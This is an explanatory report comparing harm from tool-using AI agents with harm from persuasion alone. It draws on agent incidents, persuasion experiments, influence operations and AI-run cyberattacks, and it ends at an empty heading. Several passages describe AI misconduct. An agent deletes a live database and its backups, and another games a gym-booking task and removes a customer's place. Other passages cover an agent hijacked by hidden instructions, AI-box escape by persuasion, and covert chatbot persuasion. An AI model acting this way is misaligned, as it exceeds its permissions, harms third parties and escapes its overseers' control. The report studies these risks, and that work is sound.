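# How AI Systems with Tools and Network Access Can Cause Harm, Compared with Persuasion Alone

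## What changes when a language model can act as well as write?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of writing. Most people first used them as chatbots, which answer questions but leave any action to the person. Developers have since connected the same models to other software. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Depending on which tools its owner has connected, an agent can search the web, edit files, send email, run programs or pay for things.

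A model that can only write does harm mostly through its readers, when someone believes a false claim or follows bad advice. In this report, "persuasion alone" means harm that occurs only because a person read or heard the model's words and then chose to act or changed their mind. This is broader than the everyday sense of persuasion, since it includes a manager who follows a mistaken tip as well as a voter whose mind a chatbot has changed. An agent can cause harm in the same way, but it can also change a database, an account or a machine directly.

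### How text becomes action

A model with tools still produces only text, but other software can act on that text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". The builder of the agent first supplies a list of tools, describing each one and the information it needs. When the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation, and sends everything back to the model. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer. The loop repeats until the output contains no tool call, or until something else, such as a length limit, stops it.

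When a user asks a language model about tomorrow's weather in Oslo, the model writes a call to a weather service. The software contacts the service and returns "4 degrees, rain", which the model includes in its answer. If the tool is an email program instead, a few similar lines of text send a message to a stranger. Anthropic notes that the model can describe such an action, "but only a tool can perform" it.

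Some tools let an agent do much more than others. A shell is a text interface through which a person or program gives a computer commands, such as to copy a file, install a program or erase a folder. Web access lets an agent fetch pages and, with a browser, fill in forms and press buttons. A "computer use" agent operates an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that such an agent can do anything a person could do with a computer and a browser, without needing a special tool for each job.

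Accounts limit this reach. A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder may enter a system, and permissions set what the holder may do there. An agent with a manager's credential can do whatever the manager can do in the database. An agent that can only read customer records might leak them, but it cannot alter them. In the first version of the framework, from January 2026, IMDA offered the rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

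Builders can also put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. IMDA ranks agents by what their tools can reach, from only a sandbox, to an organisation's internal systems, to external services that other people run.

### The customer records

Suppose the manager of a small firm types "clear out old customer records", meaning the records of customers who have bought nothing for ten years, but the model uses a cutoff of two years.

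A model that can only write returns a short explanation and a database command that would delete the records of everyone without a purchase in the last two years. No records are deleted until the manager decides to use the command, logs in, and decides to run it on the live database. That takes two human decisions, or three if the database program shows a confirmation box. At any of these points, the manager may notice the words "two years", ask a colleague, or forget about the task.

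Given the same five words, an agent that can write to the database makes one call to look up how the customer table is laid out, a second to count the customers with no purchase in two years, and a third to delete them. No human makes a decision between the agent's output and the damage. The agent then reports that the job is done.

Earlier, someone connected the agent to the database, someone chose a credential that allowed deletion, and the manager typed the request. They made these decisions before the words "two years" were written, so none of them decided on this deletion.

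Whether the count stays at zero depends on how the firm has set up the agent. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, and the example has a different outcome at each level.

| Set-up | Where a person comes in | Human decisions between first output and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can only write | The manager uses the command, then runs it | 2, or 3 with a confirmation box |
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approval of every call | 3 |
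| Agent and human collaborate | Approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database | 1 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approval at critical steps, such as deleting a database | 1 if the rule covers deleting records, otherwise 0 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Possible audit afterwards | 0 |

These counts probably make the approval settings look more effective than they are, because people use them less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they were still watching but had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in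 when something went wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise edits to a draft, but it is of little use against a deletion that finishes before anyone has read about it.

A person who approves an agent's tool calls one at a time can miss harm, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is harmful. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 test tasks with this structure, though it tests agents rather than the people who approve their actions.

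In April 2026, something similar to the customer-records example happened to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, said a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

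### The channels of action

A channel of action is a kind of route from a model's output to an effect in the world. Tools open six that matter for harm:

- entering systems without permission, for instance with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software;
- misusing granted access, where the system lets the agent in and the damage comes from what it does there, as with the customer records;
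- moving money or goods, by making payments, trades or orders;
- collecting private data about people who have not agreed to it;
- affecting physical things, through software that controls machinery, laboratory equipment or buildings;
- altering software or AI systems that others rely on, so that the harm reaches people who never dealt with the agent.

Developers and governments have their own official categories for these risks, and the six used here overlap. An agent might enter a system without permission to collect private data, then use the data to move money. Jennifer Tang and Tiffany Saadé of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026) that tools that carry little risk individually can carry more when used in sequence. A tool that reads the customer table is fairly safe if the agent can't send data out,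 and an email tool is fairly safe if the agent has nothing confidential to send, but an agent with both can leak the whole table.

Email also makes it harder to separate acting from persuading. If an agent sends ten thousand fraudulent messages, the tool lets it reach many people, but nobody loses money until a recipient believes a message and decides to act on it.

### Five points of comparison with persuasion

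The most basic change is that harm no longer requires a person to decide to act on what the model wrote. Persuasion alone works only through someone who could have refused, and who is often answerable for what they then did. People are still commonly involved when agents act. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%), which is roughly the reverse of what one would want. The figures come from one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and "in some way" is broad, so the 73% figure does not mean that someone checked that share of the actions before they happened.

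Second, a system that can act can do harm faster than one that can only persuade. Persuasion has no effect until people have read the words, thought about them and done something, which may take minutes or years. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. IMDA warns that agents can make decisions too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Tang and Saadé compare chains of tool calls to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another briefly wiped out roughly $1 trillion in market value. Those programs were not language models, and the comparison holds only for agents that deal with other fast automated systems. An agent that needs a delivery or a bank's approval still has to wait for it.

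The advantage of acting over persuasion is less clear when it comes to scale. One model can talk with millions of people at once, but its influence is limited by how many of them it persuades, which researchers try to measure in persuasion experiments. An agent is limited by what it can access. Within those systems, it needs very little effort per victim, because one command can delete a single record or every record, and an agent that has logged in once can take thousands of actions. It can do nothing to other systems unless it finds a way to get more access.

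The fourth point is reversibility. A person who has changed their mind can change it back, but what they did in the meantime may be permanent. A deleted record can be restored if there is a good backup (the PocketOS request deleted the backups too), but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the calls in its study irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. The study also counts each call separately, so long programming sessions with many small file edits weigh heavily in its results.

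Some companies already use this measure to decide how much their agents may do alone. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

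The last difference is traceability, meaning how well an investigator can work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible. Tool calls should make it easier to establish what happened, because software can log each one with its exact time and content, while the link between a conversation and something a person did three weeks later depends partly on that person's thinking. Establishing who was responsible is harder. A database log usually records which credential was used, so if the agent borrowed the manager's, the log shows the manager. Tang and Saadé observe that even administrators may not know whether a human, an agent or some mixture of the two took a given action. One remedy in the January version of IMDA's framework is to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, and to record on whose behalf it is acting.

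### Who or what causes the harm

An investigator who has identified the channel knows how the damage happened, but not which of four possible sources the harmful action came from. In misuse, the user intends the harm and directs the model to help. In hijacking, an outsider redirects the agent with instructions hidden in material it reads. In a misaligned action, the model chooses to do something harmful that neither its user nor an outsider asked for. In a mistake, the model tries to do what the user asked and fails.

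Misuse, hijacking, misaligned action and mistakes can all lead an agent to delete records from the customer database. It is misuse if an employee who is about to be fired tells the agent to erase the records out of spite. It is hijacking if a customer submits a complaint form with a hidden instruction to delete the records, and the agent reads the form and complies. It is misaligned action if the manager asks the agent to make the monthly report run faster and it deletes half the customers because a smaller table is quicker to search, although it had recorded in its notes that the firm still needs them. The agent that read "old" as two years made a mistake. In all four cases the channel is misuse of granted access, and the log might show the same delete command.

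The source of the harm matters because the remedies differ. A model that refuses malicious requests would help with the angry employee but not with the misread word. A good backup helps in all four cases, though it doesn't prevent any of them. In their tests, Feng and colleagues similarly separate the harmful outcome from the way harmful intent enters the task, because the same outcome can come about in several ways. Their scheme assumes that someone intends harm, so it doesn't cover mistakes or misaligned actions.

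Misaligned actions and mistakes are the hardest causes of harm to tell apart. In August 2026 Australian media reported on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's cyber security agency, treated the case as an example of "specification gaming", in which a system achieves its stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. On that reading, the action was misaligned. If the assistant had no information that the place belonged to somebody else, the removal would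 look more like a mistake, though the other customer would have lost the place either way.

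## How much harm can a model do through persuasion alone?

The assistant that booked the gym classes needed access to the gym's system. Long before language models had tools, some writers on AI risk argued that a capable enough AI would need no access because it could persuade people to act for it.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could persuade a person to release it, using a role-play he called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI whose only contact with the world was a text chat. Another person played a gatekeeper, having said beforehand that nothing could persuade them to let it out. They talked for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky could not offer any real reward. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. He never published the transcripts, so nobody can check what worked.

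The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed social manipulation among the abilities that could bring an AI to power, because the AI could use it to win over its gatekeepers, recruit human supporters and sway governments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that before an AI can act on its own, "it could convince humans to act on its behalf". People can do physical work, unlock buildings and spend money, so on this view a chatbot can do whatever its readers can do by persuading them to do it.

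If an AI can only persuade, every step of a harmful plan depends on a person, who may refuse, delay or report it. Suppose an AI asks strangers, one at a time, for help with something plainly improper. One in a hundred agrees, one in a hundred reports it, and the rest ignore the message. If a single report ends the attempt, the AI has an even chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports it. The chance of success falls to one in eight if the plan needs three accomplices, and to about 3% if it needs five. In general, if a share *a* of people agree and a share *r* report, a plan that needs *k* accomplices works with probability (*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*k*.

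So a low success rate protects people only because some of those the AI asks will report it. Otherwise, it could keep asking until someone agreed. A more persuasive AI raises *a*, but it could also lower *r* by making the request look harmless. The reply is weakest here, because people can only refuse or report what they recognise as wrong. The AI-box games are evidence only about *a*. Some people who felt certain they would refuse agreed in the end, but in a game where doing so released nothing.

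### Models against expert persuaders

Researchers have since measured how persuasive real models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

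The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, compared with 8.3 points for competitive debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

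Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, though the gain could have been due to chance. The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length.

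The model's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could give. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A model may therefore be almost as persuasive when it argues for something false.

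People can change a rating without giving anything up, so in their last experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

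This experiment comes closer than the others to the AI-box argument, since people did something because a model asked them to. But most people already approve of giving a few pence to a well-known children's charity, so the result is weak evidence about whether the participants would hand over a password or help with something they thought was wrong. They had also agreed to sit through the conversation for pay.

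The effects faded, too. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters more for a political movement, which needs people to stay convinced, than for a scammer, who needs the victim to believe only until a bank transfer goes through.

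There is more direct evidence about false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Their beliefs shifted substantially towards the side the model argued. People who heard the case for the conspiracy came away trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it. But later corrections reversed the false beliefs. The conversations that promoted a conspiracy also had little effect on what people wrote in mock social media posts, whereas those that argued against one had a large positive effect. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to try.

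### The same persuasion in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, participants were certain to have a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that certainty. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly gave 1,422 of them a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening over the next eight weeks. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

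If the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the single open conversation would have moved it by 21. These figures are shares of people, so they are not comparable with the points on the 0 to 100 scale above. A finer measure, based on three questions, did show a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

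The main reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. This was after the researchers, disappointed by the first five weeks, had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it. They had also picked the issue because it touches on jobs and money, which people ask chatbots about. Elections come up less often. The researchers cite figures from Anthropic that put elections or voting at about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

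When the subject did come up, the argument was short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings later saw over twice as many of these arguments as users with few openings, but were no more persuaded. Some people noticed, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that argued harder might therefore lose customers.

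Timing may explain part of the gap between 1 and 21. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended, but many users had seen the covert arguments weeks before being surveyed. In the British experiments, only about 14% of the AI's effect remained after several months. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would end up close to the covert effect. This comparison draws on two quite different studies, but Velez and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in their own data. Among people whose chats had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole group, though still less than a third of the open effect.

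A determined company could also try harder to persuade people than the researchers did. The researchers used only a deliberately restrained written instruction and did not train a model to persuade. Their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A shift of 1 point, if it is real, could decide a close election when much of the electorate uses one company's chatbot.

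The experiments measure averages, which is a more basic limitation on their use as evidence about the AI-box argument. We can learn little from an average shift of 1 point, or 13, about the rare person whom a chatbot might lead into doing something disastrous, and a boxed AI might need only one such person. The studies do give good reason to doubt that today's chatbots are changing the politics of whole populations.

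### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside experiments, it should be visible by now, since campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. One place to look is influence operations, in which people try to shape opinion while hiding who is behind the effort. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Influence operations mostly manipulate. Many of their operators now use models to run software as well as to write, so these operations also show what tools add.

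Researchers grade these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published in 2020. It runs from one to six according to how far the content travels beyond the accounts that planted it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) applies the scale to operations that used Claude, and OpenAI, where Nimmo now works, applies it to those that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives a Category One example, in which posts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a campaign to promote an index that praises Russia and denigrates the West. OpenAI put that campaign at the low end of Category Three.

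| Category | How far the content travels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | False claims on X about ChatGPT users' data |
| Two | Several platforms or communities, but no real audience | About 70 fake news sites |
| Three | Several platforms, with some signs of a real audience | The pro-Russian index |
| Four | Picked up by established media | Scripts on a Central African radio station |
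| Five | Repeated by prominent people | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response or concrete action, such as violence | None of the operations discussed here |

The fake news sites belonged to a French advertising agency. Its operators used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, often slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. About 70 matching X accounts promoted the sites, and about 250 others commented. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little engagement from real people.

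Staff at a technology company in Istanbul made more use of tools. They used Claude's coding agent to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with roughly a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site, and voter profiles for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform could also generate artificial views, and one request was for a million of them on the prime minister's account. Such views may make a politician look popular, but they don't mean that any voter has read a post. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well.

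The operation with the widest reach of the three relied on Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station in the Central African Republic that had been on the air for years before anyone there used Claude. A Russian speaker in the country used Claude to write stories for the station with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. According to the investigators who tipped off Anthropic, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it.

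Nimmo had identified the problem two years earlier, when OpenAI published its first report on such operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted that none of the five operations in the report scored above Category Two. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Nimmo as saying that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but that without a believable way to put it in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across". Operators had never been short of text. An agent can open accounts and publish around the clock, but it still needs an audience, and the operators who had one mostly got it from media that people already followed.

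The low scores are limited evidence of how much harm persuasion can do. AI companies often catch an operation while its operators are still building it, so some of these campaigns failed because Anthropic stopped them. Companies may also never learn of operations that hid well. The scale also measures spread rather than belief or harm. The Category Four rating shows that the scripts got onto the radio, but not how many listeners believed them. The Malaysian operators fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician, which could do damage without reaching a large audience.

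### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had found better ways to reach people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarised both. The Iranian operators pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors under seven invented bylines, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

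The same operators used the same model for the articles and the comments, and only the route to readers differed, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as influence operations offer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. It also reports that, across the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed since 2024, those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

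The Russian campaign was the first OpenAI rated Category Five. Its operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, and used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. They also said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warned that the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

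The Category Five rating applies to the whole operation, including its local staff, so it does not measure how much ChatGPT contributed. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their own superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

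The local staff also weaken the reply to the AI-box argument. According to Antoniuk, the centre recruited people in Latin America to do research, apparently without telling them about Russia, and OpenAI believes they did it in good faith. Each task looked like ordinary work, so they had no reason to refuse or report anything, and *r* in the arithmetic above was close to zero. This required human operators to set up an organisation that looked real from the inside. An AI that could only write would have to persuade someone to set one up, while an agent with email, a website and a means of payment could in principle do much of that itself. Neither campaign shows an agent doing so.

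### Where words obtain access or money

Some harms start with persuasion and continue without it. A phishing message tricks someone into giving up a credential or otherwise letting an attacker in. This may take only a few seconds, and afterwards the attacker no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Becoming suspicious the next morning helps only if the recipient reports it in time for someone to shut the attacker out. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to set up its phishing sites, send the emails and watch for victims, while a human stepped in mainly to adjust the process. One of the group's phishing platforms gave it access to mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

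Scams usually count as persuasion alone because the victim sends the money, though tools can make the deception more convincing. One case in the same report is a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

A blackmail threat depends on access the blackmailer already has. Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. With Claude's help, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. A model that can only write could have drafted the demand, but it would have had no stolen data to back it up. The company could still refuse to pay, but refusing would not get the records back. An agent can also pressure someone without being told to, as one did to a software maintainer.

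## How are people using AI agents to break into computer systems?

In most known break-ins that involve AI, a person decides to break in and uses an agent for part of the work. That person may be a criminal who wants data to sell or a spy who wants a ministry's email. People were breaking into computers long before language models existed, so it matters how much of the work agents now do and whether their help makes the harm worse or only quicker.

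### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation usually has five stages. The attackers first find organisations with something worth stealing and a weakness that might let them in. They then get in, often with a stolen password. The first machine they reach rarely holds what they want, so they move through the network, collecting more credentials. When they reach the data, they take it. Finally, criminals sell the data or threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. Spies usually skip this last stage because they want the information for themselves.

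An agent with a shell can do much of the work of breaking into a system itself, while a chatbot can only give advice or write code. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude gives the fullest public account of how attackers share the work with agents.

| Stage | What agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Search for weak systems and build lists | Choose whom to attack |
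| Getting in | Try stolen credentials, run phishing campaigns, exploit flaws | Set the goal and adjust the process |
| Moving through the network | Run commands and collect more credentials | Give directions, in some cases at every step |
| Taking data | Copy and sort it | Review the results |
| Extorting or selling | Help build the shops that sell it | Decide what to demand, and from whom |

How much of the work attackers give to the AI varies a lot between cases. Some attackers used Claude only as a programming assistant. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a human chose each target. A few left teams of agents to work on many victims at once, for hours or days, with very little supervision. Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a human directed every step, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm.

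### From one campaign to many

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude's coding agent to automate 80 to 90% of the tactical work and broke into some organisations. The percentage is a share of tasks, so it counts the few decisions that everything else depended on, such as which organisations to attack, the same as any other task.

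By September 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted the same way of working. The Russian espionage group whose phishing sites were described earlier targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days reverse-engineering the kit. Agents extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's tools, and rebuilt any that were detected.

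Financial criminals worked faster. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. In another ShinyHunters case, the attackers started with one credential stolen from a developer and had full control of the victim's cloud systems roughly three hours later.

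A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company and citizens' home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The group's AI agents kept searching for undiscovered flaws in security products while its members were away.

A single French-speaking activist ran the smallest operation, which targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

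The activist ran the campaign for a month using stolen AI accounts. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen access saves attackers money and helps hide their identity, because the records show the account's real owner. This is the same traceability problem as in the customer-records example, except that here the attacker wants the confusion. Some criminals now attack AI companies to get this kind of access. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty of them in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to do so.

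Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like. The company also sees only what attackers do with Claude, and some details come from the attackers' own boasts. On the other hand, the attackers carried out all of these intrusions with models weaker than Anthropic's most capable ones.

### Attacks with nobody in the loop

Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results in Anthropic's cases. But on 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the attackers had connected several agents and language models into one system. It looked for weaknesses in widely used software, then wrote and used code to exploit them, all without human involvement.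 It could also remove rival attackers' back doors.

Google knows little about who the attackers were. Its analysts inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

One of the Russian comments was an instruction to the system's user on where to enter the keys for its AI models, so a person had to set the system up and start it. "No human in the loop" describes how the break-ins happened once it was running. Somebody still decided to use it for break-ins, which makes this misuse in the same way as the ShinyHunters thefts.

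Ten days later, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) gives figures from Florian Schütz, director of the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers got into four of the five targets. Three of the five were operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Two of those three attacks succeeded but caused no major disruption. Nobody has named the victims or identified the attackers.

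The success rate of four out of five probably overstates how often such attacks work. The victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report an attacker who got in than one who made a few attempts and gave up. The agency's first notice, two days before the interview, described only successful attacks, so the target of the failed one may have come forward later.

In the same week, Italy's national incident response team described larger attacks that it had observed itself, in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The team noted that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to look at the order, quantity and origin of incoming traffic.

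Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more optimistic about detection. It considers today's attacking agents noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones might be quieter, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The two agencies may be describing the same thing, since a request that looks innocent alone can look suspicious among thousands of others. An agent that attacked the AI company Perplexity in late October and early November sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's own agent platform first flagged the activity, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The attacker ran almost entirely on its own and spent two weeks on Perplexity without reaching its internal services or private customer data, but related attacks obtained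 cloud credentials at two other companies.

### What the incident counts measure

The most detailed public tally of these attacks is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that lists reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he built the site. By 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 cases. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, did part of the attack semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25.

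| Year | Reported cases | AI ran some or all of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Each entry is a published report of one operation, so the total could be higher or lower than the number of attacks. The list omits attacks that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet. A single entry may cover hundreds of victims, as the theft from the software supplier's customers did.

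The number of recorded cases can grow even if the number of attacks doesn't. Suppose there were 2,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of 2025 and 2026. If the share that somebody noticed and wrote up rose from 4% to about 9%, recorded cases would show the same growth, from 80 to 177. Such a rise in reporting is quite possible, because AI companies have begun to publish long reports on misuse and journalists now look for these stories.

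The proportion of cases that AI ran rose from none in 2024 to 45% in 2026. This is harder to explain by increased reporting, because more reporting of every kind of attack would not change the proportion. The proportion could still be too high, because attacks that AI runs are surely more newsworthy.

The quality of the evidence varies too. The site lists 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 have sources from two or more independent publishers. Miessler says he has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong". MIT similarly warns that its own analysis of AI incidents relies on voluntary reports of uneven quality.

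The list also includes crimes other than break-ins. Its early entries include a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and fraud by video call, which belong with persuasion because the criminals deceived someone and didn't need to enter a computer system. If Google's analysts are right that their case was the first fully automated attack, most of the 25 cases that AI ran "on its own" must meet a looser standard than Google's.

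### The test on the UK's hardest simulated network

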